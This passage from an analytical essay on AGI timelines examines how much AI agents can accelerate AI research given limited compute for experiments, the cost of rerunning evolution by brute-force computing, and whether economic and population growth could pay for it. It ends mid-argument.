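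Well-specified tasks have a clear right answer or a score, which excludes most of what Kirgis and colleagues tested and several of the gaps on Hassabis's list. A model that could learn on the job for a year might score no better on a benchmark that takes an hour. Scores could therefore rise twice as fast without speeding up the search for the insight behind such learning, and they could stay flat in the year somebody found it.

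METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in late November. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder. If so, agents help with large insights mainly by freeing people to think about them.

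How much AI coding speeds up research depends on how researchers spent their time before. A reader's comment on a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, gives a simple example. If writing code took half of their time, and nothing can speed up or replace the other half, researchers would get at most twice as much done even if AI made coding instantaneous.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons in the opposite direction and infers a much larger effect on researchers. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. Training compute has not accelerated, so she infers that algorithmic progress must have more than doubled its pace. If algorithms used to contribute half of all progress, they must now be improving three times as fast. If they contributed two-thirds, they must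 be improving 2.5 times as fast.

Researchers also need experiments to make algorithmic progress. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and that research effort is the square root of their product. Tripling the effort with the same compute then takes nine times as much labour. She raises that figure somewhat because researchers have already used up the easy ideas, and guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The company's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

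Given the assumption about experiments, a tenfold gain in labour would only double the speed of progress.

### How far agents can replace experiments

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people use more of one thing when another becomes relatively expensive. Suppose researchers' pay doubles compared with the price of compute. If the elasticity is 0, a company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher. If it is 1, the company doubles that amount, and if it is 2.58, the company multiplies it by six.

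The elasticity also determines how much a company gains from extra agents when its compute for experiments stays fixed. In this table, labour and compute start out equally important, and research effort starts at 1.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

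If the elasticity of substitution between AI agents' labor and compute for experiments is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits total research effort, however many agents the company adds. If the elasticity is above 1, effort can grow without limit as the company adds agents, even if it buys no more chips for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If research needs only compute in general, this implies an elasticity of 2.58, so agents could largely replace experiments.

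But the models grew too. Testing whether an idea works in the newest model takes an experiment of nearly that size, and the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra agents add nothing without extra experiments.

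The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. That ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute that year on experiments rather than final training runs. Using a fixed ratio also means the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they accept that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

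Later work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, models how AI could replace human thinking in research, but it deliberately leaves out limits on compute for experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. METR's view is probably the best-informed available, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis behind it.

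If AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, and the company's compute for experiments did not also start growing faster, the elasticity can't be close to zero. But it could still be well below 1. Suppose it is 0.5, and that people account for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI. Ten times as much labour would then multiply effort by 2.5, which is within the range Cotra needs. A thousand times as much would multiply it by just under three, compared with 32 on Cotra's own assumptions. The two models fit this year's figures about equally well, but they predict very different effects from another hundredfold increase in agents.

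A company might raise the ceiling by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests. Agents might become good at such predictions, and careful researchers already save compute by choosing and designing experiments well. This would help least with ideas that work only at scale, since small tests tend to understate their benefit.

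## Whether enough computing could reach AGI with no new insight

If neither people nor AI agents find the missing insights, growth might still bring AGI by making those insights unnecessary. The argument goes like this:

1. People already know a procedure that would produce AGI if somebody ran it with enough computing.
2. The economy will eventually grow large enough to pay for that much computing.
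3. So AGI will arrive even if nobody has another new idea about how to build it.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) come closest to stating the full argument that enough computing could produce AGI without new insight. In their version, evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, and computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the process. They drew on earlier arguments by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, and they wanted to test the argument more than to defend it. They expected the computing to come from faster chips, not economic growth. The hope that growth could supply the rest of the computing comes from economic history, since growth has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, as Coefficient Giving notes.

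The procedure is evolution in the extreme version of the first premise, and training today's models on a much larger scale in a more modest version. Whether either procedure would work is a separate question from whether the world could ever afford the computing.

### Rerunning evolution

A rerun of evolution would start with a simulated world and a population of simple animals, each controlled by a small network of artificial neurons. The animals that do best leave offspring whose networks are slightly altered copies of their own. The program repeats this until some descendant passes a test of general intelligence, and nobody has to understand how that descendant's network works.

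Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing evolution used in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation, which multiplies three numbers:

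- The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds.
- About 10^21 animals were alive at any one time.
- Each performed about 10^4 FLOP a second, like a nematode worm.

All the animals together therefore performed about 10^25 FLOP a second, and over 10^16 seconds that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

Worms dominate the estimate because there are so many of them and they were probably common throughout evolutionary history. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP a second each, perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP a second, which is close to the worms' total, but there were no people for nearly all of that history.

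All three numbers are rough. Cotra warned that her figures were still in flux, and the top of her range for evolution is 10^52 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. She used evolution only as a guide to how much computing a modern training run might need, not as a plan for a simulation. Epoch AI explains that she gave it a weight of 10% among six such guides and reserved another 10% for the chance that all six were too low, so she didn't treat evolution's total as certain to be enough.

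Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead. They started with 10^19 insects, gave each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP a second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The low figure appears to be a mistake. Their simplest simulated neuron takes about one FLOP a second, so running 10^25 of them a billion times faster than real time would take 10^34. With that correction, the year's total runs from about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and Cotra's estimate is just below that range.

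For comparison, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so by Cotra's estimate the world's animals did as much computing every two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that if computing translated directly into ability, a model like GPT-4 should have got about as far as worms evolve in a second or two. Engineers evidently get far more out of each FLOP than evolution did. But the comparison overstates their advantage a little, because GPT-4 learned from the writing of humans, whose brains were already the result of all that evolution.

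### What the simulated world costs

Sempere accepts that a literal rerun of evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as people. But he objects that Cotra counted only the computing needed for the animals' brains, not for their environment. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network, and a simulated worm needs soil, food and other worms.

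How much this adds is hard to estimate. Sempere's low-end example is the game Minecraft, which needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP a second. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that such a computer would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in a billion years. A system used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere would perform about 4 × 10^29 in the same time, and both totals are negligible next to 10^41.

But a single copy of Minecraft can't hold 10^21 worms. Suppose the world got as much computing as all the brains in it, 10^25 FLOP a second. Spread over the Earth's surface, that would give every patch ten metres square about four times what Minecraft needs. But each worm would get only 10,000 FLOP a second for everything it touches or eats. If every worm needed its own copy of Minecraft, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48.

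An extremely realistic simulation would need far more computing. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* allows one FLOP a second for every atom in ten billion people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. The total is about 10^60 FLOP. A real molecular simulation would need even more, because atoms affect one another.

Ege Erdil, one of the economists who studied Stockfish, avoided having to count worms by starting from sunlight. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. After rough allowances for waste, Erdil estimated that everything on Earth could have performed about 10^45 FLOP in a billion years. But as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so a simulation might need more than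 10^45 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulated world has to be realistic. AI programs already learn in abstract settings, such as games and mathematical proofs, and an artificial world designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. Robots could use the real world, so no environment would have to be simulated, but they would be limited to its speed and might take millions of years to repeat the important steps of evolution.

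### Evolution may have been lucky

Even a perfect simulation of evolution might not produce intelligence again. Intelligence may evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000. Observers would find that it had evolved on their own planet in either case, because planets where it didn't evolve have no observers. If the second possibility is right, a simulation using 10^41 FLOP would be very unlikely to produce intelligence.

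Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. On one approach, the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so your own existence is no evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve.

Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Far more observers like us would exist if intelligence evolved easily, so the assumption practically rules out the idea that our evolution was a rare stroke of luck. But it also implies, oddly, that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom understand why people might object to drawing such strong conclusions from so little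 evidence.

Without the self-indication assumption, the evidence has to come from things that weren't necessary for observers to exist, such as the intelligence of octopuses. Their last common ancestor with people was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. So evolution probably didn't need much luck to get from the first nervous systems to a clever animal.

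Evolution may have needed luck to produce neurons at all, or to get from clever animals to people. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth, but that isn't strong evidence that it is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach it might prevent any other from following.

Timing provides another clue. Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and considers only the few who succeed. They will have spent about as long on a lock that normally takes ten hours as on one that normally takes a hundred, because anyone who was slow at either ran out of time. The time left at the end will also be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

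The Earth will probably stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion years. If the very unlikely steps in human evolution were typically that far apart, there can't have been many. With seven such steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth did. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one of these steps occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

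But this limits only the number of lucky steps. A lock that normally takes a million years to open would seem no harder to the winners than one that takes ten hours, so even a single step could have been extremely unlikely.

According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil used a model of how often civilisations arise in the universe to estimate that luck multiplies the computing needed by at most 10^6. That would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10^47. He also suggested that no correction is needed if all the important abilities evolved in the last ten million years. A programmer rerunning evolution would have to repeat only the improbable steps whose results programmers don't already know how to build. If neurons were the improbable step, for example, the rerun could start with neurons.

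### The energy bill

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP a second on 700 watts, or a little over 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that rate, 10^41 FLOP would take about 10^29 joules. The world uses roughly 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so a rerun on today's chips would take as much energy as the world uses in about 170 million years. Even if people could capture all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, collecting that much energy would take 25,000 years.

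The answer depends enormously on which estimate of the computing is right.

| Total FLOP | Basis | Years of present world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | Cotra's estimate, cut by ten orders of magnitude | 0.02 (six days) |
| 10^36 | Cotra's estimate, cut by five | 1,700 |
| 10^41 | Cotra's estimate | 170 million |
| 10^45 | Erdil's estimate from sunlight | 1.7 trillion |
| 10^47 | Cotra's estimate, with Erdil's maximum for luck | 170 trillion |
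| 10^60 | Every atom simulated | 10^27 |

Better chips would reduce the energy needed, but physics limits by how much. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Erdil assumes that one FLOP involves 100 to 1,000 erasures. On that assumption, a chip at this limit would be roughly a million times as efficient as today's, and the rerun would still take as much energy as the world now uses in 50 to 500 years. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less, but they are still experimental.

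Time is also an obstacle, because the generations have to run in order. Simulations of neurons typically advance in steps of about a millisecond. If a chip that ticks two billion times a second could complete a step on every tick, it would run two million times faster than real time, and 600 million years of evolution would take 300 years. If the chips also had to exchange messages at each step, which takes around a microsecond, the run would last 600,000 years. Buying more chips wouldn't shorten it. The programmers would have to simulate far fewer generations or much shorter lives than natural evolution involved, and they would need some reason to think this would still work.

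### The ideas that brute force still needs

Nobody has a program that would produce AGI if run for long enough on a large enough computer. Somebody would have to design one first, and some of the design decisions look a lot like missing insights.

A simulation of evolution can find only the brain designs that its search covers. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, doesn't expect the simulated world to be an obstacle, since virtual reality is already good. But she thinks evolution searched a much larger space of brain designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover, and that nobody knows how to specify that space. Real brains have complicated feedback connections, and their wiring changes during life. If the search leaves out a necessary feature, it will fail however long it runs.

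Making the search space as large as possible doesn't solve this problem. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. There are far more possible genomes than that, and even far more ways to write a few lines of code, so evolution can have tried only a minute fraction of possible genomes. It succeeded because small changes to a working animal often produced another working animal, and some of those were slightly better. A programmer would have to find a way of describing brains with the same property.

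Attempts to do this on a small scale have been disappointing. In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world in which short computer programs copied themselves and competed for processor time. They soon evolved parasites, and then defences against parasites, but eventually they stopped producing anything new. Most later artificial worlds have had the same problem. These worlds were tiny compared with the Earth, so perhaps they only needed more computing. But they may have lacked something that nobody has identified, in which case the first premise is false as it stands.

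The selection rule is another difficulty. Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, and intelligence is often a poor way to do that, because large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. An animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. After hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, most animals are still worms and insects. Engineers would want to select for intelligence directly, with a series of increasingly hard tests. But someone would have to design tests that lead from a worm's abilities to a mathematician's in steps small enough for small mutations to cross.

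Recognising success should be easier, though a human-level brain produced by the simulation would at best resemble a newborn hunter-gatherer. Somebody would have to find a way to communicate with it, and it would need an education before it could do a skilled person's work. The education would take little computing. At 10^15 FLOP a second, 30 years of human thought is about 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what it took to train GPT-4.

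Shulman and Bostrom list many ways in which engineers could reduce the computing the search needs. Engineers could use electricity, so they wouldn't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. They could also avoid the contests between parasites and immune systems that take up much of natural selection, and the mutations that keep occurring even though they have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say how much computing this would save, and thought it might be five, ten or even 25 orders of magnitude. They doubted that it would be enough to make the argument work.

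These savings weaken the claim that AGI needs no new insight. If engineers find ten tricks that each cut the energy needed tenfold, the total falls from 170 million years' worth to six days' worth, but the search then depends on ten insights and is no longer nearly mindless.

The argument still has some value, because some insights are much easier than others. Leaving out parasites, for example, is a simple idea. Simulating evolution might let people replace one deep discovery about how minds work with a lot of ordinary engineering. Chip designers would also need new ideas to reduce the energy required, but these would be about hardware rather than AI. So the argument supports the conclusion that AGI might not need another breakthrough, but not the stronger claim that it needs no new ideas.

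### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against forecasting AI from biological quantities. He thinks progress depends on new paradigms, so the first AGI will use methods that nobody can describe yet, and the amount of computing that evolution used is almost no evidence of how much those methods will need. Ahuja and Schmidt illustrate his point with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked from simple scripts and that no amount of computing would have turned into GPT-3.

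Scott Alexander similarly imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that ships are getting longer every decade, and forecasts space travel for the year when a ship will be as large as the moon. The trend was real, but people got to space by inventing rockets.

Carl Shulman replied that when researchers get more computing, they usually find the best algorithms for that amount soon afterward, so a shortage of ideas rarely holds the field up for long. The history of the transformer gives this some support, since its advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computing. But Shulman's reply doesn't support the no-insight argument, because even if he is right, AGI may need several new ideas that researchers will find only after they get more computing.

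Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends it as a way to set limits on the date of AGI. On this reading, evolution gives an upper limit of 10^41 FLOP. AGI might take far less, but Karnofsky's argument requires only that it not take more.

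Yudkowsky's objection does not refute such a ceiling. He expects new paradigms to bring AGI much sooner than Cotra predicted, but a rerun of evolution could still work eventually. He denies only that anyone should plan around it. The more serious objections to the ceiling are that evolution may have reached intelligence by luck, that simulating the world may take too much computing, and that people may not know how to set up the search.

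### Scaling what already works

Few people expect anyone to rerun evolution, but many more believe the modest version of the first premise, that scaling known methods would be enough. Cotra's view was close to this. She thought it likely that researchers could "figure out how to combine" the algorithms of 2020 with an amount of computing somewhere between that of a human lifetime and that of evolution, and train a transformative model within a few years of trying. Her view still allows for a good deal of ingenuity in working out how to combine them.

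In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, asked what researchers might have built in 2020 with the ideas they already had but a trillion times as much computing. His examples included an enormous language model, an agent trained on a huge collection of video games, and a shortened rerun of evolution. He thought it very likely that something of this kind would have been transformative.

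GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a trillion times as much is 3 × 10^35. That is still 300,000 times less than Cotra's figure for evolution, so rerunning evolution with it would require ways to use less computing. On today's chips, 3 × 10^35 FLOP would take as much energy as the world uses in 500 years, but the thought experiment deliberately ignores practical limits. If you think that a trillion times more computing would almost certainly have been enough, you can't also think that AGI is missing an insight that computing can't replace, though you probably do think so if you expect the extra computing would have made little difference.

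Known trends can't settle whether more computing alone would reach AGI. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and a trillion times cuts it to a quarter, if the trend lasts that long. Nobody knows what a model with a quarter of GPT-3's error could do, because no formula connects prediction error to the ability to run a business or invent a theory.

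Experience since 2020 favours scaling, but doesn't isolate its effect. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and was far more capable. In February 2026, Alexander argued in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra had been right to expect AI to keep improving as effective compute grew. But effective compute includes better algorithms. Laboratories also introduced training on human feedback and models that reason before answering, so we can't tell how far the ideas of 2020 would have gone with more computing alone.

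Scaling also requires more text. Under the rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so 100 times the compute requires ten times the text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule, one training run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP would use all of it. That is a little over a thousand times GPT-4's compute. Kokotajlo's trillionfold run would need about 3,000 times the usable stock.

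Running out of text doesn't mean that scaling has to stop. Laboratories already know how to reuse text, add video, or have models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. But such practice is much less useful for messy work, where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

Power and money are less of an obstacle to a run of that size. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, 3 × 10^28 FLOP spread over 100 days takes about 3.5 gigawatts, the output of three or four large nuclear reactors. The actual figure would be somewhat higher because chips need cooling and sit idle part of the time. If a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, the run costs $30 billion. Without better chips, another thousandfold increase would take thousands of reactors and about $30 trillion, more than a quarter of the world's yearly output. So people could test the modest premise with roughly today's hardware up to perhaps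 a thousand times GPT-4's computing, but scaling beyond that depends on cheaper computing or a much larger economy.

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing in about 2028. He worries that it could also slow algorithmic progress, if that has depended on compute more than he supposed. He also mentions that improvement might get harder near the top of the human range, where AI has fewer examples to learn from, and that AI might get stuck for lack of continual learning if written notes turn out to be a poor substitute for memory.

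In principle, a company could achieve continual learning by brute force, giving a model a memory by retraining it from scratch every night on all the original data plus everything that happened at work that day. This would need no new idea, but for a model of GPT-4's size it would take about 240 megawatts for each artificial employee, which is wildly impractical. With a million times more computing per dollar, it might even be cheap.

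The retrained model might learn almost nothing from a day at work, because one day adds very little to trillions of words of text and today's models need far more examples than people do. Bigger models have so far been somewhat better at learning from a few examples. If they become good enough at it, more computing can solve the problem. If they don't, the company could retrain its model every night for years and the model would still make the same mistakes.

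## Whether population and the economy could grow enough

Cotra estimates that rerunning evolution would take 10^41 FLOP, which would cost about $10^23 at 10^18 FLOP per dollar. That is nearly a billion times annual world output, and 10^14 times the cost of a billion-dollar training run. If AI developers always spend the same share of world output and computing never gets cheaper, the economy has to grow by a factor of 10^14 before they can pay for it.

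At a steady growth rate of 3% a year, this would take about 1,075 years. It would happen sooner only if growth sped up, as it has in the past.

### More people, more ideas

One explanation for the past acceleration is a loop in which more people find more ideas, and better ideas feed more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a short model. Output Y depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land, which he sets to 1:

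Y = A · p^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra farmer on the same land adds less output than the one before. Kremer assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population grows when income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Income therefore returns to subsistence, and better technology leads only to more people. If technology improves by 1%, population rises by 1/(1−α) percent, which is 3% when α is two-thirds.

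The other half of the loop is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population, θ · p, where θ measures how inventive each person is. Combining the two halves gives

growth rate of p = θ · p / (1 − α)

So a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Kremer's figures roughly fit this. In 10,000 BC there were about 4 million people, growing by 0.0045% a year. By 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2% a year. Over that time, the population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold.

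Kremer's simple model sets φ in the idea production function to 1, which is higher than most estimates, but he shows that growth still speeds up with a lower φ. If φ is 0, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, and the growth rate rises with p^(2/3).

The loop applies to the world as a whole, not to each country separately. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere, not because Belgians invented most of the technology they use.

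### A curve that reaches infinity

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a more general formula to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC:

growth rate of y = s · y^B

Here y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. For any B above 0, the growth rate keeps rising and y reaches infinity in a finite time.

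In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population figures. They predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population was about 8.2 billion in July 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), and the prediction proved false.

Roodman preferred output to population because he thought it a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. He also added random shocks so his model could produce alternative histories. In some, growth explodes before 3000 BC, and in others it hasn't by AD 5000. His best estimate of B was 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

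The model fits most of the 12,000 years well but the last 200 poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was much higher than the model predicted from earlier data, and since 1990 it has been lower than predicted. If output had followed a smooth curve with Roodman's exponent that reached infinity in 2047, it would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth was a little over half that.

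### The wait at steady and accelerating growth

Roodman's exponent is close to 0.5, at which the growth rate rises with the square root of output. If growth starts at a rate g, the time needed to grow by a factor F is

t = (1 − F^(−B)) / (B · g)

With B at 0.5, g at 0.03 and F at 10^14, t is about 67 years instead of 1,075.

| Size of the economy (today = 1) | Years at a steady 3% | Years if growth accelerates | Doubling time by then, if growth accelerates |
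|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 20 | 16 years |
| 10 | 77 | 46 | 7 years |
| 100 | 154 | 60 | 2.3 years |
| 10,000 | 307 | 66 | 12 weeks |
| 10^14 | 1,075 | 67 | 73 seconds |

The last row shows why the 67 years is not a realistic forecast. The accelerating economy reaches the required size about three and a half minutes before it becomes infinite, and by then it would have to rebuild itself twice over every few minutes. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman explains that the formula treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread instantly. Real inventions take time to adopt, and any delay would prevent infinite output.

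Energy would run short earlier. If energy use grew in proportion to output, an economy about 7,000 times as large as today's would need all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The steady economy would reach that size in about 290 years, and the accelerating one less than a year before the end. An economy can also grow without using more energy, by making better films or medicines, but that would not help with brute force, because any given chip needs a fixed amount of energy to perform 10^41 FLOP. When Roodman added natural resources to a version of his model, explosive growth used them up and output collapsed.

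According to the formula, the amount of resources required has little effect on the wait if economic growth accelerates. Cutting the requirement by a factor of a billion then shortens the wait by about two and a half months, compared with nearly 700 years at steady growth. So the case for relying on growth instead of new insights depends almost entirely on whether growth will accelerate, and for how long.

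### Doubts about the smooth curve

The ancient population figures behind these curves are very weak. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He thinks the evidence fits a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a long, smooth acceleration. A one-off jump would give little reason to expect another.

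Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that the data for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. A 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to change the conclusion. But he thought this removed evidence on both sides. Growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better. A theory with several separate jumps also has more adjustable numbers than a smooth curve, so it ought to fit better even if wrong.

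In his reply to Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0. That is fair, since the table above uses a B of only 0.5. But Roodman also conceded that growth may come in episodes, and that these may all be over. Episodic growth could still lead to an explosion. Robin Hanson, who modelled history as a series of exponential eras, extrapolated to a next era in which the economy doubles within days or weeks.

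Benjamin Jones, an economist (not the Charles Jones of the idea production function), accepts that growth accelerated a lot. If it had always been as fast as it has been since 1870, people a few centuries ago would have been too poor to eat. But he rejects an argument in Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving. Growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% a year to 3%, so the report treats another tenfold rise, to 30%, as possible. Jones replies that the ratio depends on the starting point. If growth was once zero, it has already risen by an infinite ratio, and that doesn't make infinite growth likely. The rise of about three percentage points is the firm fact.

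Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. He also thought a huge increase in output might be less strange than it sounds. World output per person was about $10,000 a year, so giving everyone the life of someone who spends $1 million a year would require a hundredfold increase. At 30% annual growth, that would take about 18 years.

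The experts in a survey that Coefficient Giving cites agree with Jones. All of them thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. But Davidson's impression is that they didn't specialise in such long-range forecasts, and on average they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The organisers also reminded them only of 20th-century growth and didn't ask them about AI.

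### How the loop broke

Even if the smooth curve describes the past accurately, it can predict the future only if the loop behind it still works. That loop stopped working in the richest countries in about 1880, when people there began to have fewer children as they became richer.

Kremer's fuller model shows how this can happen. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so when technology improves fast enough, incomes rise above subsistence. People have more surviving children as their incomes rise from a low level, but fewer once incomes are high, so further improvements then add wealth instead of people. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. World population growth peaked later, at 2.1% in 1968, because poorer countries went through this change later.

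Once extra output no longer leads to more people, it can still pay for machines and research, but these have diminishing returns if the number of workers doesn't rise in response. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the most plausible models then need an exponentially growing population just to keep growth exponential. These models therefore fit the past 150 years, in which output per person in the leading countries has grown steadily, at about 2% a year.

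Population won't provide that growth for much longer. The UN's *World Population Prospects* (2024) projects a peak of around 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline by 2100. The Census Bureau expects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. An August 2026 paper by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author puts the peak much lower and earlier, at 9 billion in 2056, according to *New Study: Global Fertility May Fall Below Replacement in 2026*, by the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026). Even the highest of these peaks is only about 30% above today's population, which is negligible compared with a factor of 10^14.

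Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author also consider a future that resembles the old loop, in which the richest countries again have the highest birth rates. They expect even those rates to be below replacement, so the population would still shrink.

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones worked out how a shrinking population would affect the discovery of new ideas. Suppose a field finds ten ideas a year, past ideas neither help nor hinder the search, and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year. The field finds 10 ideas in the first year, then 9.9, then 9.8, and never finds more than about 1,000 in total. If ideas also get harder to find, the total is lower. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a φ of −2 for the whole economy. At that value, if productivity starts out growing by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, productivity would never reach twice today's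 level. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards stagnate while the population dwindles.

A shrinking population is a serious problem for a plan that takes 1,075 years, but a much smaller one for AI research in the next few decades. AI researchers are such a small share of the population that their number could keep growing long after the population peaks. A world with a shrinking population might still find six more insights about AI, but it would never become 10^14 times richer.

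### The circle

Most economists who take explosive growth seriously expect it to come from AI. In the loop that Coefficient Giving describes, AI systems take the place of children. Other models reach a similar result with machines alone, without new ideas. If machines can do all the work, more machines produce more output, which pays for more machines, and there is no fixed supply of workers to cause diminishing returns.

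This is circular as an explanation of how the world might reach AGI, because AI that can replace people is already AGI or close to it. Roodman's curve isn't circular, because it doesn't include AI, but it describes a world in which richer people had more children. Coefficient Giving also makes an argument from ignorance, that 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another acceleration. That argument isn't circular either, but it gives no reason to expect the acceleration before AGI.

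The best reply is that AI might restart the loop long before it can do every task. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that growth explodes if extra AI labour improves technology and raises output enough to produce a still larger addition of AI labour. Whether it does depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, labour's share of income, and how fast ideas get harder to find in each field.

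In a simplified version, suppose AI can do a fraction f of the tasks in every sector, including research, and the amount of AI labour rises by 1%.

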